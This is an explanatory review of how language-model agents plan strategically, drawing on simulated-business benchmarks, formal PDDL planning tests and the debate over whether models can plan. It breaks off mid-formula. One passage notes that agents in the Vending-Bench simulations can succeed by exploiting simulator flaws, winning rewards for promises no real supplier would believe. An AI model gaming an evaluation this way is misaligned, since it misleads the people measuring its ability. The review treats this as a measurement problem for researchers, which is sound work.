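# How well language model agents plan strategically with tools and live data

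## What strategic planning by an AI agent is and how it is tested

Strategic planning means choosing a course of action toward a distant goal, and revising it along the way, when important facts are uncertain, resources are limited and rivals often want the same thing. Researchers now test whether AI agents can do this. These agents are programs in which a language model chooses each step, and many can search the web, query databases, send e-mail or spend money. The tests range from logic puzzles to real web shops, and an agent that does well on one can do badly on another.

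### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers first train a model to learn patterns from an enormous amount of data, then train it further by rewarding good answers. On its own, a model answers a question and stops, and it has no information about events after its training data ends.

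An agent runs a language model in a loop in which the model reads its input, acts, observes the result and starts again with more information. Suppose an agent manages a single drinks machine. The surrounding software sends the model the morning's stock count. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request written in a fixed format, to get a supplier's current price. The software carries out the request and adds the answer, $0.80 a can, to the model's input. The model then makes another tool call to e-mail the supplier an order for 50 cans, and the supplier replies that delivery will take five days. The price and the reply are live data, meaning current information about the world that reaches the model through search, market feeds, databases or e-mail.

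The harness is the software around the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists its usual parts, including a catalogue of tools, a memory that lasts between sessions, and a context manager, which selects what part of the growing history goes back into the model's limited input. Sources define the term differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and calls the added tools and memory a "scaffold". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms. The wider sense of "harness", which includes the tools and memory, is more convenient.

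The guide also notes that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) give an example in *CEO-BENCH*, a test in which an agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days. When they moved two leading models from the benchmark's own minimal harness to commercial ones designed for programming, both models took fewer steps per simulated day and did worse.

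### Plans, policies and strategies

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that "can make plans to achieve goals" and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to mean that an agent's outputs would count as planning if a person had produced them, without claiming that the agent has an inner life. Because the Consensus definition includes planning for every agent, it is too broad to separate fixing a software bug from running a company. Three narrower terms help distinguish such tasks.

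Strictly, a plan is a fixed list of actions, such as ordering 50 cans on Monday and filling the drinks machine on Saturday. It works when the planner knows in advance what every action will do. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as "whenever fewer than 40 cans remain, order 50". It can handle surprises because the action depends on what has happened. A strategy is a policy for reaching a distant goal under uncertainty and competition. For the drinks machine, it might include keeping cash in reserve for a possible price war, even though the reserve looks wasteful on any single day.

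*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent by having it run a small company for a simulated year. It models the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, with a set of states S (everything that is true of the company and its market), a set of observations O, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward R, which is the net change in the company's funds. At turn t, the agent receives an observation o_t that reveals only part of the state s_t. It then chooses a sequence of actions a_t, and the state becomes s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t). The agent's goal is to finish the year with as much money as possible.

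One observation does not reveal the state, so a good policy has to use the whole history of observations. In YC-Bench, some clients secretly increase the work after the agent has accepted a contract, making the deadline nearly impossible to meet. These clients offer attractive pay, and the agent can identify them only from a record of failed jobs. The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of conversation, so an agent that does not write these clients' names in its notebook will take their contracts again.

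### Four demands that a long task need not make

A long task is not necessarily strategic. Chen and colleagues describe the usual tests of agents as ones where the agent gets a clear goal, acts for a short time and soon learns how it did. A task with hundreds of steps can keep most of these features if its goal and environment don't change. Reid and colleagues argue that software suits agents especially well, and is also good for training them, because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. They see no such check for long-horizon planning, where early errors compound over every later step.

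*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated football club for 20 years and names four demands of the job: hidden information, consequences that build up over time, an environment that responds, and conflicting goals. The drinks machine example can show all four, using invented numbers.

The operator buys cans at $0.80 and sells them at $2.00. An order placed today arrives in five days and must last another five, until the next delivery. The drinks expire soon, so the operator throws away whatever remains when new stock comes in. Today the operator must choose between ordering 50 cans and ordering 75.

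The operator cannot see whether the spot is quiet, with demand for about 10 cans a day, or busy, with about 15. Sales on the first three days were 10, 14 and 13, a total of 37 cans. A quiet spot would average 30 over three days and a busy one 45, so the figures fit both about equally well. If the two are equally likely, an order of 50 sells out either way and earns 50 × $1.20 = $60. An order of 75 earns $90 at a busy spot but only $40 at a quiet one (50 × $2.00 in sales less 75 × $0.80 in cost), for an average of $65, which is $5 more than the smaller order earns. An operator who knew which kind of spot it was could order 75 or 50 accordingly and would average $75, so knowing is worth $10 per delivery. Football managers in FM-Bench face the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody sees a player's true ability and every scout has a permanent bias. One mid-tier model let a player push its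 wage offer from 12 million a year to 18 million, step by step, because it could not judge what he was worth.

The effects of a decision are also delayed. The operator finds out whether the order was right between day six and day ten, and a correction ordered on day six arrives on day eleven. By then the operator has lost the sales or thrown out the spare cans. In FM-Bench, spending on young players and facilities pays off years later, while debts build up in the meantime. The model that overpaid its player also went insolvent, with wages above revenue.

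If a rival across the street cuts its price and demand falls to 30 cans over the five days at either kind of spot, the order of 50 earns $20 and the order of 75 earns nothing. If p is the probability of a price cut, the smaller order earns 60 − 40p dollars on average and the larger one 65 − 65p, so the smaller order is better when p exceeds 0.2. Unlike the chance of rain, p can depend on what the operator does, because discounting drinks to sell 75 cans may provoke the price cut that makes 75 cans too many. In Chen and colleagues' simulated market, a competitor similarly responds to the agent's quality improvements by raising customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the added quality. In FM-Bench, each rejected bid for a player raises the seller's hidden price. The models still kept bidding too low, and the median model made 30 offers for every player it signed.

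Last, the operator has more than one goal. Suppose the landlord ends the lease if the machine stands empty for a full day. At a busy spot, 50 cans sell out in three days and eight hours, which leaves the machine empty for well over a day and a half. Ordering 50 cans is safer in a price war but puts the lease at risk, so the operator has to decide how much the lease is worth before choosing an order. In FM-Bench, the club's board judges both match results and financial discipline, and it fired one small model in every run.

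### From formal problems to real money

Researchers test planning in four main settings, which trade control for realism.

| Setting | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Formal problems with an automatic checker | Complete: exact rules, exact verdicts, as many new problems as researchers want | Low: every fact is known and nobody reacts |
| Simulated worlds | High: every model can face the same world, and researchers can change one feature at a time | Middling: all four demands can appear, but only in the form the designers gave them |
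| Live forecasting or trading | Limited: no reruns, and luck takes a long time to average out | High for information, lower for action, since the agent seldom moves events |
| Real operations with real money | Least: few runs, each in its own circumstances | Highest: real customers, competitors, laws and payment systems |

For a formal problem, researchers write down the starting point, the goal and the exact effect of each action, often in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A checking program then runs through the proposed plan and accepts or rejects it. These problems involve none of the four demands and require only a sequence of steps that works, which can still be very hard to find.

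Simulations restore the demands and let researchers remove them one at a time. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from their simulated market, the task became much easier, which is good evidence that the competitor had caused much of the difficulty. Nobody can run that experiment on a real market. However, an agent may succeed in a simulation by exploiting the simulation's flaws. Chen and colleagues cite the Vending-Bench series (the current version is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*), in which a language model plays the suppliers and can reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. For that reason, they wrote most of their own market as explicit rules.

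In live forecasting, the outcome does not exist yet, so it cannot have leaked into the model's training data or its search results, but researchers have to wait for it. A backtest is quicker. Researchers replay past events and try to show the agent only what people knew at the time, but the replayed events cannot react to what the agent does. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of StockBench, an earlier trading test that replays real market prices, which the agent's own trades never move. The agent's task there is closer to forecasting than to competing with rivals who respond to its moves.

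Real operations contain all four demands without anyone having to design them. Anthropic described its trial, in which a model ran a small shop in the company's office, as the logical next step after a simulated vending business. By December 2026, such tests included Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents devised and ran 15 businesses of their own, all at a loss. *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for AI systems' tendency to do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. A gap between simulated and real results is not enough to show whether the simulation left out a real-world demand or the agent simply had one bad month.

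### Yardsticks

For formal problems, researchers count how many the agent solved, which is called coverage. For businesses, they usually measure the money left at the end. An agent cannot raise this score by describing its work well. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of things when the attempt ends. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

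A final balance means little without a comparison, and the choice of comparison can change whether the result looks good or bad. In the company simulation of Chen and colleagues, the best run of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, turned $1 million into $12.6 million. That is 80% of the $15.8 million that a fixed program without a language model earned in the same market, and less than 1% of the $2.2 billion that the researchers loosely estimate to be attainable.

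The simple rules used for comparison vary greatly in sophistication. Chen and colleagues searched through many settings of that fixed program, which held its prices constant and adjusted capacity to recent use, and reported the best. The program was, in effect, tuned to a market that was new to the agents. The rule that He and colleagues use is much easier to beat. It takes the best-paid contract on offer, assigns every employee to it and moves the clock forward.

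Comparisons with people depend just as much on who is tested. Six volunteers who had never played FM-Bench before managed a club in it. Four of them permanently lost their jobs before the 20 years ended, and the best scored 74.64, against an average of 90.94 for Claude Fable 5. This is a fair comparison with beginners, but it doesn't show how someone with a few practice runs, or a professional, would do.

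Comparing agents with an estimated best result avoids that problem but has others. Wang and colleagues wrote a program they call an oracle, which plays by the same rules as the agents but can read all the hidden facts, and it averaged 95.54. Claude Fable 5 comes close to that score, but this doesn't make it nearly perfect, because the oracle is only a good script with perfect information. The researchers put a loose upper bound on the score at about 145. The scale is also logarithmic, so agents a few points apart may have had very different careers. The part of the score for trophies is 18 × ln(1 + H/60), where H is the number of honours points, so a club with 1,200 honours points scores only about 12 more than a club with 600.

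Finally, agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, and researchers can summarise the same attempts in ways that give very different impressions. In an example from Anthropic, an agent succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is about 98%, which is the relevant figure for a programmer who can discard the failures. Its chance of succeeding all three times is about 42%, which matters more to a customer who cannot discard them. Chen and colleagues' headline balances are each model's best of three runs. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came second among the models, with $11.3 million, but the company it ran went bankrupt around day 190 in each of the other two runs.

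## Four views of what present agents can do

Researchers draw four conclusions from tests like these. Some hold that agents can already plan and are getting better at it. Others think that agents do bounded tasks well but do not yet work toward distant goals. A group at Arizona State University argues that a language model can propose a plan but cannot guarantee that it will work, so dependable planning needs an outside checker. Some reviewers of the literature find that the evidence is too noisy, and that agents are too rarely compared with simple alternatives, to support a general verdict. Each view grew out of a different kind of test, which explains much of the disagreement.

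### Planning has arrived and keeps improving

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, make this case for formal planning. They consider planning problems a good test because researchers can check every answer exactly, make the problems as hard as they like, and draw them from fields as different as puzzles and manufacturing. They argue that a model that succeeds across such problems must be reasoning and not just remembering. They generated new problems, to reduce the chance that the problems had appeared in the models' training data, and gave the models no tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, against 234 for the best specialised planning program, while the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. They conclude that the question of whether language models can plan is close to being answered.

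The model may have solved some problems by recognising old ones under new names, but recall cannot explain the whole result. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, and the model's intermediate text shows that it still recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure alone. On the four it did not recognise, it solved almost as many problems as it had with the original names.

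The claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Any valid plan counts as a success, however wasteful. The researchers leave open the problems that involve durations or quantities, and they say that specialised programs still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan. They do not guarantee that any given plan will work, and they used a validation program to reject invalid ones. The specialised programs also need far less hardware. They run on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 GiB.

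Andon Labs is also optimistic, and expects models to manage entire businesses soon. It argues that an agent can manage a business only if it stays coherent for a very long time, that Vending-Bench 2 measures this over a simulated year, and that the results keep improving. A straight line through the results of models that set new records rises by $822 per month of release date and fits closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, from a starting balance of $500. Each record must exceed the last, so the steadiness of the rise is better evidence than the rise itself. Applying this to real businesses also requires assuming that coherence is the main thing agents lack, which the simulation cannot establish.

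### Good at tasks, weak at steering

Chen and colleagues argue that running a company takes more than individual skills added together, because facts are hidden, results come late and the market keeps changing. In CEO-Bench, their simulated software company, agents had 34 tools and a 19-table database. Most agents produced valid tool calls and database queries, and the best wrote programs that forecast cancellations and cash under several scenarios. Yet only three of 16 models ended even their best run with more than the $1 million they started with. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million partway through a run, but its best finish was $33,260. Chen and colleagues conclude that current models take plausible actions but fail when those actions have to build on one another.

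This is a claim about degree, because some agents already have part of the ability. The two strongest Claude models forecast their own cash four weeks ahead far more accurately than three weak models did. They also wrote more if-then contingencies into their notes, though this was measured crudely, by counting the word "if".

Long time horizons may not be the main problem. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation from 500 days to 50, no model finished above its starting balance. They take this as a sign that agents struggle to coordinate decisions even for a near goal, but it could also mean that 50 days is too short for anyone to earn back the early spending.

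The evidence also goes out of date quickly. On Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra finished with about 60% more money than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest OpenAI model in the CEO-Bench comparison. Chen and colleagues also ran every simulation from the same random seed, reduced the company's product to a single quality number, and left out compliance, security and fundraising. Their results support conclusions only about certain models in one demanding market, and the researchers don't claim to show what language models can ever do.

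### Models propose plans, outside checkers guarantee them

The Arizona State group, led by the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati, has changed its argument more than its conclusion. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) was a response to claims that GPT-3, then OpenAI's latest model, could reason. The researchers objected that the tests behind those claims, such as short sums and common-sense questions, needed only shallow reasoning. Their own test used Blocksworld, in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Planning software wrote the questions and checked the answers. GPT-3 did badly on problems that people find easy. The researchers were not surprised, because a language model produces the most likely continuation of a text, and nothing in that process guarantees sound reasoning.

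An essay in Communications of the ACM then argued more generally that nothing in the training or use of language models suggests that they can do principled reasoning, although they are "amazing idea generators". *Position*, by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), gives the fullest version of the argument and includes both claims.

The researchers argued that a language model cannot be reasoning its way to an answer, because it takes the same time to produce each next token, or piece of a word, whether the question is trivial or has no general method of solution. Their test results were consistent with this. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, and the results got worse when the researchers disguised the names of objects and actions, a change that leaves the logic of a problem intact and makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. They inferred that the models were doing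 "approximate retrieval", which means producing something close to plans in their training data.

Kambhampati and colleagues disputed the common hope that a model could at least catch its own mistakes. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but they argued that this is true only for systems that compute, and that a system that retrieves answers should not be expected to check them better than it finds them. They cited an experiment on graph colouring, the task of colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 was as poor at checking colourings as at finding them. Asking it to criticise its own work lowered its score, because it rejected correct colourings it had already found.

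The group's explanation for the many papers that reported success was that researchers had often confused knowledge about planning with a plan that someone can execute. A model can write a convincing wedding plan in which two steps conflict, and nobody notices until someone tries to carry it out.

Kambhampati and colleagues concluded from these premises that the model should propose plans and a reliable outside checker should accept or reject them. They call this arrangement LLM-Modulo. Every plan that passes is correct by the checker's rules, but the model may never propose a correct one. They meant this as a middle position, and they criticised researchers who used language models only to translate problems into formal notation.

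Within months OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning models". These models write a long intermediate text before they answer and so spend more computation on some problems than on others, which weakened the premise about fixed effort. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1 in its first week. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* called the result a "quantum improvement" and said that OpenAI seemed to have trained the model as an approximate reasoner. It solved nearly all the small block problems but fewer than a quarter of those that needed at least 20 steps. When the goal was impossible, it usually offered a full plan anyway. From this point the group wrote less about what models cannot do and more about their cost and lack of guarantees.

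In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) explained the improvement within their theory. Developers have a model attempt questions whose answers a program can check, then reward correct attempts. On this account, the outside checker is now used during training, so the model guesses correctly more often but is still guessing. The researchers also doubt that the text a model writes before its answer records any reasoning. They tested models that other researchers had trained to imitate the steps of a search algorithm, and found that these models often wrote invalid steps and sometimes reached the right answer anyway.

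The group has not been entirely consistent about how much these models differ from earlier ones. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 fundamentally different. A year later Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that the extra training of DeepSeek's R1 had changed only which texts the model was likely to produce, and that it was still unclear whether such models go beyond approximate retrieval.

By July 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Kambhampati spoke of "wondrous times" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). His working hypothesis is still that models do approximate retrieval, which he now places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He adds that ordinary software guides and checks the output of many successful systems. A model that works alone can follow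 steps only up to a limit, its "inference horizon", which newer models have extended unevenly. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed in the same article, saying that the model had reasoned its way to the proof as a person would, without Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. He attributed the influential failures that Apple researchers had reported earlier to a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have.

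Bubeck's example is strong evidence that a model doesn't need a checker to find a hard answer, but it doesn't help a user who lacks the answer decide whether to trust the next one. The group's flat claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for the kind of problem on which they first made it. Their claim about guarantees does hold, and a high score cannot refute it, because even Corrêa and colleagues needed a validation program to tell the good plans from the bad.

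Other researchers have kept working on such guarantees. In one set-up from *SokoBench* (2026), a test built on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the model writes only a formal description of the puzzle and a conventional planning program finds the solution. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes a more ambitious method, in which a language model writes a program meant to solve every valid problem of a given type, along with a proof that trusted software checks. Both methods need someone to state the rules of the problem exactly. Nobody can write a program that certifies a shop's price for next month, and Kambhampati and colleagues offer formal guarantees only "where possible".

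### Too little evidence for a general verdict

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that make predictions in fields such as finance, weather and health. Its first premise is that a forecast tests skill only if the outcome has not leaked to the agent. For models that forecast numerical series, researchers cannot reliably detect leaks through the training data.

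Even a valid score may not show which part of a system produced it. In one study, researchers removed the language model from several forecasting systems, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Researchers in a larger study found that the language model did help, and they attributed the earlier result to too narrow a range of tests. The two studies used different methods, so Xu and colleagues treat the question as open. Published reports often omit the information needed to judge such cases. In a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, none of the eight about agents gave the cost of running the model, and some did not describe the harness. The survey therefore does not rank systems across papers, and it concludes that measurement is a central limitation of the field.

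Xu and colleagues also say what evidence would change their minds. They say researchers should compare the full agent with the language model alone, a classical statistical method and a model built for numerical forecasting. Researchers should also swap out the language model while keeping everything else fixed, and report cost alongside accuracy.

These complaints do not show that agents forecast badly. The survey reports that groups of language models can approach the accuracy of human crowds on questions about events, and it says text should help when news or company filings contain information missing from the numerical data. Its claim is only about forecasting, but several of its complaints also apply to simulated companies, where runs of the same model can end in profit or bankruptcy. They apply much less to formal planning, where OpenAI's models went from solving no problems with GPT-3.5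 to solving 205 with GPT-5. The problems were new and the solutions were checked exactly, and noise cannot explain such a large change.

### Five questions that divide them

The four positions are partly compatible, since Corrêa and colleagues could be right about formal problems and Chen and colleagues about companies. The groups disagree on five questions that tests can help answer. No group has addressed all five, so some of the expectations attributed to each group here are inferred from its arguments.

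The four views differ on whether skill at formal problems carries over to looser ones. Corrêa and colleagues believe that success at formal planning is a sign of general reasoning. If so, the models that lead on it should also tend to lead in simulated companies. Chen and colleagues would expect much weaker transfer, with agents that solve hard puzzles still going bankrupt once facts are hidden and feedback is late. The account of Kambhampati and colleagues implies strong results wherever developers can check answers automatically during training, as with code and mathematics, and weaker ones elsewhere. Xu and colleagues would want to see the same models tested in the same harness on both kinds of task before accepting any of these claims.

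The four views also differ on how much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from its tools. Corrêa and colleagues gave their models no tools, and if the trend they describe continues, an outside solver should add less with each generation of models. Kambhampati and colleagues expect that a checker will keep making plans more reliable and that models without one will make confident errors. Most of the agents in CEO-Bench lost money despite having plenty of tools, so Chen and colleagues have reason to think that more tools would not prevent the losses. Xu and colleagues expect that some systems would make purely numerical forecasts just as well without their language model.

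The groups would also look for different signs that an agent learns from feedback. Andon Labs reports that the top models keep using tools at a constant rate through the whole simulated year, though this does not show that they are learning. Its trend line suggests that they will get even better at staying on course. Chen and colleagues look for changes of plan. Claude Fable 5 was still revising its strategy late in its best run, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.7 soon fell back on cutting costs and waiting. They would expect most agents to behave like Opus 4.7 when feedback is slow and noisy. The argument of Kambhampati and colleagues implies that a precise error message from a checker should help a model far more than a vague signal such as falling sales, and that self-criticism should help least. Xu and colleagues cite work in which models responded to new evidence too cautiously and inconsistently,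 so they would expect learning to be uneven and want to see it in repeated runs.

Arguments from formal problems are hardest to apply to rivals, because those problems contain none. The results of Corrêa and colleagues give no reason to expect either success or failure against an opponent. Andon Labs runs a competitive version of its simulation, in which agents with machines at the same location get into price wars. If its optimistic view is right, newer models should handle these better. Chen and colleagues expect agents to do worse as a rival gets stronger, and they found roughly this pattern, though with only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A checker of the kind that Kambhampati and colleagues propose can test a plan against known rules but not against a rival's unpredictable responses, so its guarantees would probably not hold in a contest. Xu and colleagues note that publishing a forecast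 can change the outcome in a market, but they find that no existing evaluation has established such effects.

The last dispute is over whether simulations predict real results. Andon Labs built lessons from its real vending machines into Vending-Bench 2, including suppliers who try to cheat the agent, so it should expect a model that does well there to do well in a real shop. Chen and colleagues' simulation leaves out several difficult parts of the job, so they have more reason to expect its failures to carry over than its successes. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that somebody has to write the simulator, and a plan that passes in it can still fail wherever the real world works differently. Xu and colleagues expect a gap between simulated and real results and want researchers to measure it. They cite M6, a forecasting competition in which skill at prediction did not reliably lead to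 success at investing.

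## Can models solve formally specified planning problems?

The strongest language models now solve about as many hard formal planning problems as the best specialised programs. In 2023, GPT-4 still failed on most block-stacking problems with only three to five blocks. How much this progress shows about planning in general depends on what these problems contain.

### A delivery problem in PDDL

A classical planning problem consists of a list of possible facts, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), which are the facts that must be true before it can happen, so it is possible in state s only when pre(a) ⊆ s. Its effects are the facts it makes false, del(a), and the facts it makes true, add(a). The action removes the first set from s and adds the second, which produces the state (s \ del(a))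 ∪ add(a).

Suppose a truck and a parcel are both in Paris, roads run in both directions between Paris and London, and the goal is to have the parcel in London. In PDDL, the driving action looks like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The words with question marks are blanks, which the planner fills with particular trucks and cities. Two more actions complete the problem. Loading needs the parcel and the truck to be in the same city, and it moves the parcel from the city into the truck. Unloading does the reverse. Three steps reach the goal:

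| Step | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Truck in Paris, parcel in Paris |
| Load the parcel in Paris | Truck in Paris, parcel in Paris | Truck in Paris, parcel in truck |
| Drive from Paris to London | Truck in Paris, road to London | Truck in London, parcel in truck |
| Unload the parcel in London | Truck in London, parcel in truck | Truck in London, parcel in London |

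The standard validator, VAL, works through a plan in the same way. It checks the preconditions of each step, updates the state, and finally checks that the goal has been met. If the plan put the driving before the loading, VAL would stop at the loading step and report that the truck was no longer in Paris. It would also reject a plan that ended after the drive, because the parcel would still be in the truck, even though every step was possible. But it would accept a plan in which the truck drove to London, back to Paris and to London again before unloading, because a valid plan does not have to be short.

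Larger problems are hard because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. With ten parcels, two trucks and five cities, each parcel can be in any of seven places (the five cities or two trucks) and each truck in any of five, so there are 7¹⁰ × 5², or about seven billion, states. Planning programs handle this by estimating how far each state is from the goal and exploring the most promising ones first.

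### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is the test that shaped the early debate. It has about 26,000 questions based on two standard planning problems, Blocksworld and Logistics. The second is similar to the delivery example but larger. Software translates each formal problem into English, translates the model's answer back into formal steps and passes them to a validator. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It first took the red block off a blue one, which was unnecessary, so its plan took six steps instead of four. The plan still counted as a success because it was valid.

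PlanBench also contains disguised versions of the same problems, which replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings. In the delivery example, "drive" might become "xk4f" and "truck" might become "q7". The same three steps would still work, so any drop in a model's score shows how much it relied on the names.

By September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues had tested successive models on a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld problems that needed between 2 and 16 steps. The best ordinary language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. On versions with disguised names, no ordinary model reached 5%. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when given the key for translating the names back. The Arizona State group relied heavily on these scores to argue that language models cannot plan.

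OpenAI's o1-preview then solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the disguise used new random strings, which could not have been in its training data, it solved 37.3%. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. Problems of this size were easy for software, so a low score could show that a model was bad at planning, but a high score could not show that it was good.

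### Frontier models against planning programs

Corrêa and colleagues compared language models with three planning programs on much larger problems, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. They took eight problem types from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems of each type. The models received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other problem types and a checklist of common mistakes. They had one attempt at each problem and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The planning programs had up to 30 minutes per problem. Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which each won a track of the 2023 competition, solved 234 and 227 of the 360 problems, and the older LAMA solved 204.

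The table compares Scorpion Maidu with two of the models. The last column gives Gemini's results after the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

| Problem type (45 of each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
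| Floortile: robots paint a floor pattern | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: sample and photograph a planet | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360) | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead of 11 problems is best treated as a draw. With only one attempt at each problem, a gap of that size could easily be chance. It also depends on the choice of problem types. Gemini solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu on Childsnack and Spanner, but fewer on the other six types, 156 to 181. The three planning programs also have different strengths, and running all of them would have solved at least 253 problems. Still, a draw with a competition winner is remarkable for a model not built specifically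 for planning.

Corrêa and colleagues point out that the models do especially well when the same few actions repeat, as in making one sandwich after another. Gemini solved only a third of the Sokoban problems, which require looking ahead. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini did about as badly on Rovers, which requires coordinating as many as 29 vehicles, and the planning programs did about twice as well there.

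Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for the lift problem. That shows impressive accuracy, since a single impossible step would have made the plan invalid, but finding it may not have required much search. A lift can always carry its passengers one at a time, using at most four steps for each. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used a similarly safe method, putting every block on the table and then building the required towers.

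The planning programs typically solved a problem within seconds on modest hardware, while the models used orders of magnitude more time and energy. A company that already has its delivery problem in PDDL therefore has little reason to use a model that only matches the free program. Models have the advantage that they can also work from an ordinary description of the problem, but this comparison did not test that ability.

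### How much depends on the names

Stronger models lost a smaller share of their successes when the names were disguised. Out of 360 problems, GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved to none, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93 (a 41% drop), and GPT-5 from 205 to 152 (a 26% drop). Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer, though it often wrote much more intermediate text before answering, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

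Gemini recognised four of the disguised problem types (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport), but this seems to have helped it little. Disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven on those four types and by seven on the four it did not recognise. If recognition had helped much, the drop should have been larger on the unrecognised types. Gemini could still have learned general methods from similar problems in training, but people also become good at puzzles that way.

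Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, isolated the effect of names more carefully, though with a weaker model. They distinguish a problem's structural difficulty, measured by the length of its shortest plan, from how easily a model can interpret its vocabulary. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time replacing a larger share of the action and fact names with meaningless strings. The renaming did not change the length of the shortest plans.

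| Share of names replaced | Problems solved (of 40) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 75% | 15 |
| 100% | 16 |

The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed or impossible steps as the names lost their meaning. Because the structure did not change, the fall from 27 to 16 must come from the vocabulary or from chance, which is not negligible with 40 problems. In a separate sample in the paper's appendix, the same model solved slightly more disguised problems (35%) than ordinary ones (30%), which Debnath and colleagues could not explain. Those were two different sets of problems, so the result does not contradict the main experiment, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the fall.

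The study also found that software can estimate structural difficulty well without solving the problem. It uses an old shortcut from planning research, assuming that actions never make anything false. In the delivery example, the truck could be in Paris and London at once. Loading and driving would both be possible in the first round, and unloading in the second, so the problem scores 2, although the real plan has three steps. When a problem has several goals, the software adds up the rounds each one needs, so the score can also be too high. The scores still put problems in nearly the right order. Across three problem types, their average rank correlation with the true plan length was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Calculations like this can't predict how unfamiliar words will affect a model, because the score is the same whatever the names are.

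### Finding the shortest plan

On shortest plans, where Corrêa and colleagues consider planning programs far ahead, a team at Google DeepMind reached a more favourable conclusion about models. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems in which it had to dig certain target blocks out of tall towers and stack them in a given order. They chose the layouts so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

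C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

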